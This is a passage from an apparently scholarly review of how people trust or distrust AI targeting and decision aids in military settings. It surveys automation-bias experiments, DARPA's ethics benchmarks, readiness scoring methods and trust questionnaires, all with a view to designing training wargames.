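The practical reply to these objections is that the machines are already here. Ringquist and Thompson, who fear deskilling, still write that autonomous weapons and analysis models "are not going away". Vallor doubts that reversing automation is realistic. Lushenko reports research with colleagues that found senior officers supporting systems they don't trust. A player may object to the war, doubt the manufacturer and resent taking advice from software, and still have four minutes to decide about the trucks. If the player relies on bad advice, the farmers die whether or not the critics are right.

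This is a good answer to anyone who thinks calibration is pointless, but a poor one to Troath, because the inevitability of these weapons is one of the assumptions she disputes. Her argument still applies in full to governments, which can decline to buy a system, and to commanders, who can decline to use it in a particular place. It has much less force for an officer in the middle of a mission, who can refuse an unlawful order but can't reopen the decision to go to war. RUSI's *Trust in AI* partly accommodates her by including the purpose of using AI among the things commanders must be able to trust, but it still treats that purpose as something to trust when it should be open to argument.

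The point about answerability also holds, and people who want to calibrate trust can accept it. Moral buffering is less of an obstacle, because making players answer for their decisions seems to improve how they rely on the systems as well. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026) treats trust calibration as one way to preserve human moral agency, which suggests the two aims are compatible.

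The objections about deskilling and the minotaur are harder to answer because both problems can follow from relying on a machine correctly. As the aid improves, a well-calibrated player hands over more decisions, and so gets less practice and keeps less authority. The only way to prevent this is to have people make some decisions that the machine would make better. With the figures above, a player who always used their own judgement would make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, against the aid's 10. Few commanders would or should accept 90 extra mistakes in a war to keep their officers in practice. In a wargame those mistakes kill nobody, and that is a strong reason to have players decide without the aid there, provided the practice counts, which Vallor doubts.

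## Do military users trust these systems too much or too little?

Designers of a game meant to correct players' trust need to know whether players trust these systems too much or too little. If most players accept bad advice, the game should give them reasons to doubt it, and if most reject good advice, it should give them reasons to trust it. Accidents and experiments support conflicting answers, partly because the people involved differed widely in how much of the evidence they could see for themselves.

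### Two accidents that point opposite ways

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. In each case, an error in an automated aid started the sequence of events, and the units' habit of defaulting to the automated settings allowed it to continue. The British inquiry into the Tornado found causes both in the system and outside it. Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

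In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards the ship. They misread or disbelieved data that should have made them hesitate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress, but Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking.

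Operators who doubted their system more might not have shot down the Tornado, but the airliner might have been saved if the crew had paid more attention to what their system showed. Neither accident shows which error is more common. People study these cases because they ended in deaths, and nobody has counted the times a crew was right to overrule its system or right to believe it.

### Random advice about whom to kill

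The most striking experimental evidence of over-trust comes from civilians. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online. Each participant went through the following steps 12 times:

1. Eight aerial photographs of buildings flashed past, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians.
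2. One photograph came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and gave a confidence rating.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It disagreed half the time, without regard to the right answer.
4. The participant answered and rated their confidence again.
5. The participant fired a missile or withdrew.

To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike leaves. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

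| | Undergraduates | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed their decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online adults ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

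This is over-trust, but it may have been reasonable. If the robot's errors are independent of the participant's, a participant who is right 72% of the time should defer to any robot that is right more often. The robot claimed to process this kind of imagery, and the online adults rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85.

Participants could tell little about the robot's reliability from how often it disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with such a participant about 4 times in 12, and the random one disagreed 6 times. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the disagreements that the robot was faulty, but 12 cases are too few to make the fault obvious.

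Participants deferred selectively. They were more likely to keep a correct answer than an incorrect one, and those who kept their answer had been more confident in it beforehand (about 66 on a 100-point scale, against 49 for those who switched). They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdicts in a text box.

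The experiment had no human adviser for comparison. People who only partly remember a photograph may defer to any adviser who sounds sure, so the reversals don't show that a machine's advice sways them more than a person's would.

### Labels that made no detectable difference

Dobos and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets, who showed no such deference to labels imitating object-recognition software, whether the labels were right or wrong. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, playing a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In some clips a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in others the stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. The rules allowed cadets to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

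What the stranger was carrying affected the cadets' decisions. The published estimates imply that in the clearer footage from the cabin, cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes, so the cadets may have trusted the labels too little.

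The labels may also have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. For those clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but within the margin of error, they could have raised the odds of a right decision by about half or lowered them by about a third, compared with the average across all three label conditions.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. Their warning that labels might be wrong may have led some cadets to ignore them altogether. People also tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool, even one they believe is accurate. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every cadet received the warning and could see the stranger.

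### The same task for civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested many more people, though on a task with less at stake. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch. The study randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, extensively tested or still in testing, and right or wrong.

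People switched in 23% of the rounds where they could. Among those advised by the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

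The curve shows who relies on advice more, but not who relies on it too much, because it counts a switch from a wrong answer to a right one the same as a switch from right to wrong. The top end of the curve also includes few real experts, since only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

Skill made a clearer difference. After AI advice, people who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time. The type of adviser had a less clear effect. A well-tested human changed more minds than a well-tested AI, but the reverse was true for advisers still in testing.

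In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared their results with those of 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI, and background in AI.

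Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they did not test that. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets seemed to pay more attention to what they knew about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when it had been extensively tested, while testing hardly affected the civilians. The cadets were also warier of AI, and on balance disagreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

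The paper also reports that both groups rejected good AI advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Cadets rejected good advice in 44.4% of cases and accepted bad advice in 3.9%, while civilians did so in 45.1% and 9.0%. Taken at face value, these figures would make under-reliance a much bigger problem than over-reliance.

The figures for rejected advice are probably too high, however. The advice was right in about half the cases, so the 44.4% of all cases counted as rejections of good advice is nearly nine-tenths of the cases where the advice was good. If these were all real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong about nine times in ten when the advice was good, yet they had got 77% right during practice. The paper says it counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the figures make more sense if they also include cases where the cadet was right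 from the start and the AI agreed.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* study that Schneier posted about in August 2026, used far more military participants than any of the experiments above. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice even when there is good reason to, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

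Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is probably the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The findings match, and the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* lists the three as leading an experimental survey of military personnel, so the two accounts should count as one piece of evidence. In Shereshevsky's account, participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but giving them more detailed information closed the gap.

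This is the best evidence so far that soldiers don't automatically approve a machine's targets. But soldiers can be warier of a machine than of a human without trusting the machine too little. Suppose human analysts are right about 90% of the strikes they propose and the software is right about 80%. Soldiers who approve 95% of the analysts' strikes and 85% of the software's are warier of the software, as they should be. Yet out of every 100 strikes the software proposes, 20 are bad, and the soldiers approve at least 5 of those. We can't call soldiers' caution a mistake without knowing how often each source was right.

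Reports from the war in Gaza suggest much more deference. A reader of Schneier's post quotes the paper as saying that one Israeli system, Lavender, identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks, and that operators reportedly approved some in as little as 20 seconds. The reader wonders whether soldiers behave differently when researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, an operator who approved a doubtful target may have been following a lax rule without trusting the software much.

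Aversion also doesn't guarantee fewer strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If soldiers approved 90% of the human-led process's targets but only 45% of the AI system's, they would still approve about 8,200 strikes a year with the AI system, compared with 90 under the human-led process.

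### Approving a system without trusting it

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the US military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read about a system that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, or read a baseline description that left these details out (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). The officers then rated their trust in the system and their support for it from 1 to 5.

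Officers were most wary of AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust in it was 18.8% below the baseline, compared with 10.5% below when humans oversaw the strategic decisions. For battlefield systems under machine oversight, officers' support was significantly higher than their trust. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept a way of fighting they don't believe in, because senior leaders think speed will decide future wars.

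An officer can distrust an aid and use it anyway, as some of the Greek cadets with the headset may have done. Lowering such an officer's trust further might not change how much they use it. A wargame would have to address their reasons for using the aid, such as time pressure or the commander's expectations.

A second experiment from the same month and the same colleges drew nearly 100 usable responses, according to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute. Officers imagined a large war against a powerful adversary and rated nine versions of a new AI technology, which varied in purpose, precision, human control, expected casualties and several other features. Lushenko (2026) reports in *AI, trust, and the war room* that average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more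 for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when its use followed international rules.

Lushenko describes these officers as sceptical, yet even the least precise systems received trust ratings above the midpoint of the scale. The officers' trust rose with precision, as it should. The survey can't show whether their trust was too high or too low, because the systems were imaginary and had no performance to compare it with. Lushenko defines trust as an expectation that a technology will perform reliably, so the ratings measure performance trust, even though some of the systems' features concern law and civilian deaths.

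Younger people may be less careful. When Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training at US universities, they were more willing than the officers to work with AI that misidentified targets, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. West Point cadets who resisted bad advice about aircraft might still approve an inaccurate system if they expected it to bring victory, because people can recognize an error and still accept it.

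### What could explain the conflict

Four of these studies recorded how advice of varying accuracy affected people's decisions, so they are the easiest to compare. None was a wargame.

| | Holbrook and colleagues | Dobos and colleagues | Horowitz and Kahn | Kahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 135 undergraduates and 423 online adults | 81 Australian officer cadets | 9,000 adults in nine countries | 236 West Point cadets and 702 young civilians |
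| Time | 0.65 seconds to see each symbol, no limit on deciding | Clips of about 20 seconds | 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft | Same task |
| Own view of the evidence | Gone before the robot spoke | On screen throughout | Partly or fully hidden features | Same, but analysed mainly where people could check |
| Warning | The robot said it could be wrong | Researchers said labels could be wrong | Some advisers were still in testing | Same |
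| Simulated stakes | Killing civilians or sparing enemies | Shooting an innocent person or failing to protect colleagues | Misidentifying an aircraft | Same |
| Effect of advice | People reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed | None detected | People switched 23% of the time | Wrong advice swayed cadets 8.3% of the time, civilians 18.2% |

A prior warning can't explain the conflict by itself, because participants in both of the studies that disagree most received one. Still, a robot's modest remark that it can make mistakes may have less effect than a warning from the researchers. Time pressure can't explain the conflict by itself either, because Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to decide, though they could no longer see the symbol they needed.

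The most promising explanation is that people defer more when they can't check the evidence themselves. Participants who had to remember something they had seen for less than a second deferred to a robot that gave random advice, while cadets who could watch the stranger ignored the labels. In Holbrook's experiments, less confident participants switched their answers more often. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who had done badly in practice also switched more often.

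The Israeli results also fit, since it mattered less whether a human or a machine had supplied the information once participants had more detail. In the earlier experiment with search-and-rescue drones, operators who looked at the suggested routes before deciding accepted good routes much more often than poor ones.

Military background probably matters too, since cadets did better than civilians on the same task. But that difference, about 10 percentage points, is much smaller than the gap between Holbrook's participants and the Australian cadets.

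The stakes seem to affect which advice people resist. Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow the machine's advice when many civilians might die, and Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to reclassify a civilian as an enemy than the reverse. Both findings suggest that people are harder to persuade to strike than to hold fire. If so, a player could rely too much on an aid's advice to hold fire and too little on its advice to shoot, and a single trust score would hide both errors.

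The studies also presented advice differently. Holbrook's robot openly contradicted an answer the participant had just given, and in some versions it objected again if the participant stood firm. The Australian labels appeared during the clip and named objects without telling anyone to shoot. The labels were probably much easier to overlook than a robot stating its disagreement.

All four studies may also understate the danger of an accurate aid. In each, the advice or labels were wrong in a large share of the cases where people received them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which reports that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A player who has seen the artillery aid get 50 strikes right has more reason to stop checking than anyone in these experiments had. None of the four studies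 tested what people do when an aid fails to raise an alarm when it should.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could settle much of this by giving officers and civilians the same task and varying one thing at a time. Participants would look at pictures of vehicles, say whether each was a rocket launcher or a farm truck, receive advice, answer again and then decide whether to fire. The picture would stay on the screen for half of them and vanish after a second for the rest. The researchers would tell half that the adviser makes mistakes. Half would believe that the adviser was a human analyst, and the rest that it was an AI.

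Each person would judge 12 cases and receive wrong advice in six, three times to fire and three times to hold fire. The advice would always come after the person's first answer, so that a change of mind would be easy to see.

If access to the evidence is the main cause, both officers and civilians will follow bad advice far less often when the picture stays visible. If military training is the main cause, officers will resist bad advice better than civilians even after the picture is removed. If people follow the human analyst's mistakes as often as the AI's, they are deferring because they are unsure, and a game that taught players to distrust machines would not address that. Researchers would also have to score responses to good advice.

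The experiment would need about 200 people, assuming that leaving the picture on the screen cuts the share of bad advice people follow from 30% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 290 independent decisions in each group. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so six of them count as perhaps three independent ones, and each group would need about 100 people. Finding out whether the picture helps officers more than civilians would take about four times as many people, if that difference were also 10 percentage points.

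In the meantime, designers can't assume that their players will trust an aid too much or too little. They could start with a short round that mixes good and bad advice, some to fire and some to hold fire, and look at each player's mistakes separately. They should also show players the same evidence the real system would provide. A player who has only the aid's description of three distant trucks is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants. Once a drone puts the trucks on screen, the same player may behave like the Australian cadets and ignore the aid when it correctly says that the trucks belong to farmers.

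## Can a machine's ethical capability be measured?

Judging whether players trust an aid too much or too little requires knowing how good its advice is. Testers who measure a gun's accuracy on a firing range get much the same result each time. It is harder to test whether a machine can distinguish a launcher from a farm truck, and harder still to test whether it can identify strikes that would cause excessive harm.

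### From hits to excessive harm

Distinction depends partly on facts about people's minds. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons cannot understand the subtle clues that reveal what people intend. Testers can hire actors to play farmers, fighters and people trying to surrender, and will then know how each one should be classified, but not how closely the actors' behavior resembles that of frightened people on a real battlefield.

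A system can also get the right answer by luck. Devitt discusses a stricter standard from the philosopher Robert Nozick, on which a soldier knows that someone is a civilian only if the soldier would not have believed this if it were false. Testers could approximate this standard by running every scene twice and changing only the fact that matters. Suppose an aid reports launchers in 45 of 50 scenes that contain them, or 90%. In 50 matching scenes, irrigation pipes on farm trucks replace the launchers, but the aid still reports launchers in 40 because it has mostly learned to recognise long tubes.

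People can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an action is proportionate. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* assumes that acceptable measures of ethical attributes already exist, and leaves indicators for proportionality to future work. Its methods of weighting those attributes rank the same two scenarios in opposite orders, and running more simulations will not show which order is correct.

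The same divide appears in tests of language models. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses only multiple-choice questions about military doctrine, which have clear right answers. It warns that a high score shows competence at such questions, not readiness for autonomous use, because the test leaves out deception, faulty sensors and long operations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* examines models' compliance with targeting law separately from their tolerance of civilian harm.

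### DARPA's search for a benchmark

The largest attempt to measure ethical capability comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. The benchmarks follow the example of technology readiness levels, which engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is.

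In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced ASIMOV contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The programme doesn't build weapons or the software that runs them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The chief technology officer of CoVar, one of the contractors, sounded more confident, telling Military Embedded Systems that his company was "defining a new mathematics of ethics".

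DARPA set targets for the benchmarks themselves, over two phases of 12 months each:

| Target | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of test cases the benchmark can measure | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct readiness level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far researchers can cut the number of inputs while keeping most of the coverage | None | Not yet set |

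A benchmark could meet these targets and still get the ethics wrong. The "correct" level depends on what DARPA calls ground truth, which contractors have to supply as part of the benchmark. DARPA's worked example of repeatability counts how many of 50 similar cases receive the same score, whether or not that score is correct, so a benchmark that gave every weapon a 5 would be perfectly repeatable. DARPA also hopes that researchers may one day sort a machine's ethical decisions into true and false positives and negatives, as they now do for its identifications, but they would need an agreed list of right answers. An advisory group on ethics, law and society reviews the results, so people can at least compare the scores with their own judgement.

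### Arkin's readiness method

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued for years that engineers can build legal limits into weapons. With colleagues at Penn State and Lockheed Martin, he has described a way to derive a weapon's legal and ethical readiness. The method in Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with the claim that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so divide it into claims that the weapon meets each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
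2. Keep dividing until each claim is small enough for test data to support it. The researchers call the resulting diagram an ethics knowledge graph.
3. Describe a task and what can vary in it. In their example, a drone may attack enemy convoys inside set zones, and it finds one with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south.
4. Before running any simulation, score the task's ethical difficulty and the weapon's ethical capability. Evidence for capability comes from records of how engineers designed and tested it.
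5. Simulate many versions of the task and score what the weapon actually does in each.
6. Combine difficulty, capability and behaviour into a readiness level for each principle.

The level is a number, sometimes with a letter. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. The letters mark conduct beyond what the law requires. An A, for example, means giving something up to reduce civilian harm.

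Keeping the letter separate is a good idea because it prevents unusual restraint elsewhere from offsetting an illegal strike. The numbers above 1 are harder to interpret. A strike is either lawful or not, so a commander would want to know whether a 20% improvement means fewer unlawful strikes or a wider margin of safety in lawful ones.

Arkin and colleagues also describe proportionality as using no more force than the objective requires, which isn't the legal test. The smallest shell that would destroy the three trucks might still kill too many people in the grain store, so a weapon that always used the smallest sufficient shell would meet their description but could still break the law.

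They report no test results and give no formula for combining the three components.

### A drone that marked targets near bystanders

In May 2026, a team that includes Kitware published *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which breaks the same five principles down into 135 things that a simulator can record. The team then tested a simulated drone that searched an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. Across 215 test settings, they varied the drone's direction of approach, the amount of concealment, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were.

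The drone was good at classifying enemies, civilians and other objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in settings with low difficulty scores. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. A player who had repeatedly seen this drone identify vehicles correctly would have good grounds for performance trust but would be wrong to rely on it near a village.

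The failure is not very surprising, because the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target concern how confident and consistent the identification is, not who is nearby. The test was easier to score than a test of proportionality would be, because a simulator can measure the distance between a target and a bystander.

Anyone using these scores in a wargame would need to read them carefully. Each item the drone passes earns the difficulty rating of that item, and a group of items receives the lowest rating among those passed. The drone's failures don't count towards the score. They lower a separate figure called confidence, which is the share of items passed. The paper's own example works like this:

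| | Item rated 30 | Item rated 50 | Item rated 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The drone's average score would have been 30 if it had passed everything in both runs, but failing the easiest item raised the average to 40. The researchers chose this method to track successes and failures separately. It does no harm if people read both columns, but a player who saw only the score of 40 would trust the drone more because it had failed.

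The team's five-point scale of "ethical difficulty" mostly measures how hard an object is to see. Finding an object in an open field on a clear day is a 1, and finding it among clutter in the rain is a 5. But a grain store full of families in bright sunshine is easy to see and hard to decide about, and DARPA had said it wanted to measure ethical reasoning more than object detection. The team also rates each setting by its easiest factor, so a setting with a low rating may have been hard in every other respect. The drone's failures in "easy" settings are therefore a little less damning than they sound.

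The simulator can't test some things, such as whether a switch for shutting down the drone would work. Experts also have to do a lot of work to break the principles down into recordable items, and a team would have to repeat or revise that work for new kinds of mission.

### What Athena AI's review can certify

Another approach is to examine how a system's developers built it. Athena AI is Australian software that looks for people and things that soldiers may not attack and alerts the operator. These include non-combatants, people who are injured or surrendering, and sites marked with protected symbols, such as hospitals. Dobos and colleagues showed their cadets labels that imitated the software. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how Athena AI's developers included legal and ethical review in the design from the start.

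A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions based on limited intelligence, and outside experts checked them. In 2019 philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists discussed how software could support the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Their workshops produced a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also keeps a table listing each ethical risk, who must deal with it and by when.

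All this prepares for a legal review that Australia must carry out anyway. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". These reviews usually come late, when changing the design is expensive. Starting early gives lawyers a chance to influence the design, which seems clearly better than asking them to approve a finished product.

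Such a review can certify that named people considered named risks, that engineers can trace a version of the software to its training data, and that the system is lawful to use under stated conditions. Players would benefit from knowing those conditions. But the review can't certify that the next alert will be correct, and it can't show how many surrendering soldiers the software misses unless somebody has measured that.

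"Improved ethical decision making" was a core measure of the project's success, but Roberson and colleagues report no figures for it. They describe independent evaluation as part of the ongoing work. One of them also works for the company, so their account is better evidence of what the team did than of how well the product performs. A player told only that Athena AI had been through years of ethical review might have more moral trust in its makers, perhaps rightly, but would not know its error rate.

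### When trusted experts disagree

In the Moment, another DARPA programme, deals with decisions that have no agreed answer for a test to use. DARPA's *Predictive Psychological Architectures for Decision-Making* (2025), a call for related research, describes these as domains where "trusted decision-makers disagree" and "no right answer exists". Its main example is battlefield triage, in which medics with too few supplies decide whom to treat first.

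Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment program identify the attributes that explain why decision-makers choose differently, such as their willingness to take risks and whether they look for the best option or settle for one that is good enough. They then measure how closely an algorithm's attributes match those of a human whom others trust. DARPA wants to know whether people will delegate more readily to an algorithm that decides as they would.

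*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for the programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants read triage scenarios and chose whom to treat. They then saw the choices of simulated decision-makers in similar scenarios and rated how much they trusted those decision-makers. Some participants saw explanations of the choices, some could press a button to open the explanations, and some got none.

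Participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating when the decision-maker had made the same choice as they had (p = 0.02). But the correlation between agreement and trust was weak, at 0.15 among the 218 participants recruited on Reddit and 0.22 among the 45 recruited through Amazon's online marketplace. Some of this correlation may come from the survey design, because participants answered questions about both the decision-maker's trustworthiness and whether the decision-maker's approach matched their own. Those who had just seen a decision-maker make the same choice as they had would naturally answer yes to the second question.

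The evidence on explanations is weaker. Participants who got no explanation tended to give lower ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues write that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision-maker, but their estimates show a larger benefit when participants disagreed. That difference was not significant either.

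Triage and targeting involve different ethical choices. A medic chooses among people who all ought to receive treatment. An artillery commander decides whether to kill people, some of whom the law forbids anyone to attack, while an enemy may be trying to deceive the sensors. It can be fair to say that no right answer exists when a medic must choose between two wounded children, but not when a commander must decide whether to shell a farmer.

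Agreement with a user also doesn't prove that a machine is right. In some of Dobos and colleagues' clips, cadets usually shot a stranger who was holding a camera. An aid that matched those cadets would have recommended shooting, and if the triage result applies here, they would have trusted it more because it agreed with them. Matching an aid to its user makes sense only for choices that the law leaves open.

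### Two lawful commanders

Commanders can choose to set stricter limits on civilian risk than the law requires. Suppose a game contains 100 cases in which an aid recommends firing at rocket launchers, and each strike would endanger one farmer. The designers set the true risk of killing him at 3% in 60 cases, 8% in 30 and 15% in 10. The game's lawyers agree that any risk up to 20% would be proportionate for targets this important and that the force has taken every feasible precaution, so all 100 strikes are lawful.

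Commander Reid allows a risk of up to 10%, and Commander Sato allows up to 5%. When the aid recommends a strike with an 8% risk, Reid finds the recommendation acceptable but Sato doesn't, although they agree about the launchers, the farmer and the law.

| Standard | Highest risk allowed | Acceptable recommendations out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The law | 20% | 100 |
| Reid | 10% | 90 |
| Sato | 5% | 60 |

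If the aid displays accurate risk estimates, both commanders should trust the estimates equally, but Reid should trust the recommendations more than Sato should. Before seeing the details of a case, a well-calibrated Reid would expect a recommendation to be acceptable 90% of the time, and a well-calibrated Sato would expect 60%.

An umpire who scored players against the wrong limit would record errors they had not made. Suppose each commander accepts exactly the strikes within their own limit. Sato would then have rejected 30 of the 90 recommendations that are good by Reid's limit, an under-reliance rate of 33%. Reid would have accepted 30 of the 40 that are bad by Sato's limit, an over-reliance rate of 75%. Players should know before the game starts whose limit applies, and umpires should score them against it.

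A simpler solution is to enter the commander's limit into the aid. If its estimates were accurate, Sato's version would recommend only the 60 strikes she finds acceptable, and she could rely on it fully. This matches the aid to a limit she has stated and can defend, which may be stricter than the choices she would make when tired and under fire. The aid should still enforce the legal maximum of 20%, even if another commander enters 30%.

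Real lawyers might not agree on the 20%. If some thought anything above 6% was excessive, they would consider the 8% strike unlawful, and the designers would have no ground truth for it. The designers could ask several lawyers to judge every case independently before the game, and count over-reliance and under-reliance only where nearly all of them agreed. In the disputed cases, an umpire couldn't mark the player's decision right or wrong, but could record whether the player noticed the dispute and asked for legal advice before firing.

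## Can a wargame measure trust, and does it carry over to combat?

After lawyers have agreed which of an aid's recommendations are right, a game's designers still have to measure how much the players trust the aid. They can ask the players, watch what they do, or record bodily signals such as heart rate. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sorted the methods researchers have used into the same three groups in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*.

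### Asking the players

Most studies of trust in automation use questionnaires. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the best-known questionnaire in 2000. Heather Wojton and colleagues published TOAST, the Trust of Automated Systems Test, in 2020. Malle and Ullman turned their four facets of trust into a third questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | What people rate | Kind of trust |
|---|---|---|
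| Jian and colleagues | 12 statements, such as that the system is reliable, has integrity or is deceptive | Performance and moral trust, usually in one score |
| TOAST | 9 statements about how well they understand the system and how well it performs | Performance trust |
| Malle and Ullman | 16 words, such as "capable", "consistent", "candid" and "principled" | Performance and moral trust, scored separately |

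A single trust score can hide ethical doubts, which matter most here. On Jian's scale, a player who finds the artillery aid very reliable but suspects that it understates civilian harm can get the same middling score as one who is lukewarm about everything. TOAST avoids this problem only because it has no statements about ethics. Its statements about understanding a system's limitations would still be useful in a game that teaches players what to delegate.

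Malle and Ullman's questionnaire is the best suited to measuring ethical trust. It lets people answer "does not fit", so a player who thinks software can't be sincere doesn't have to make up a rating. But if many players choose that answer, the ratings of moral trust will come mostly from players who are comfortable calling software sincere.

Jian's scale has held up fairly well with newer technology. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use AI, McGrath and colleagues validated the scale for current AI applications and developed a three-question version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was. The short version, which is brief enough to use in the middle of a game, also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system, although people don't always do what they intend.

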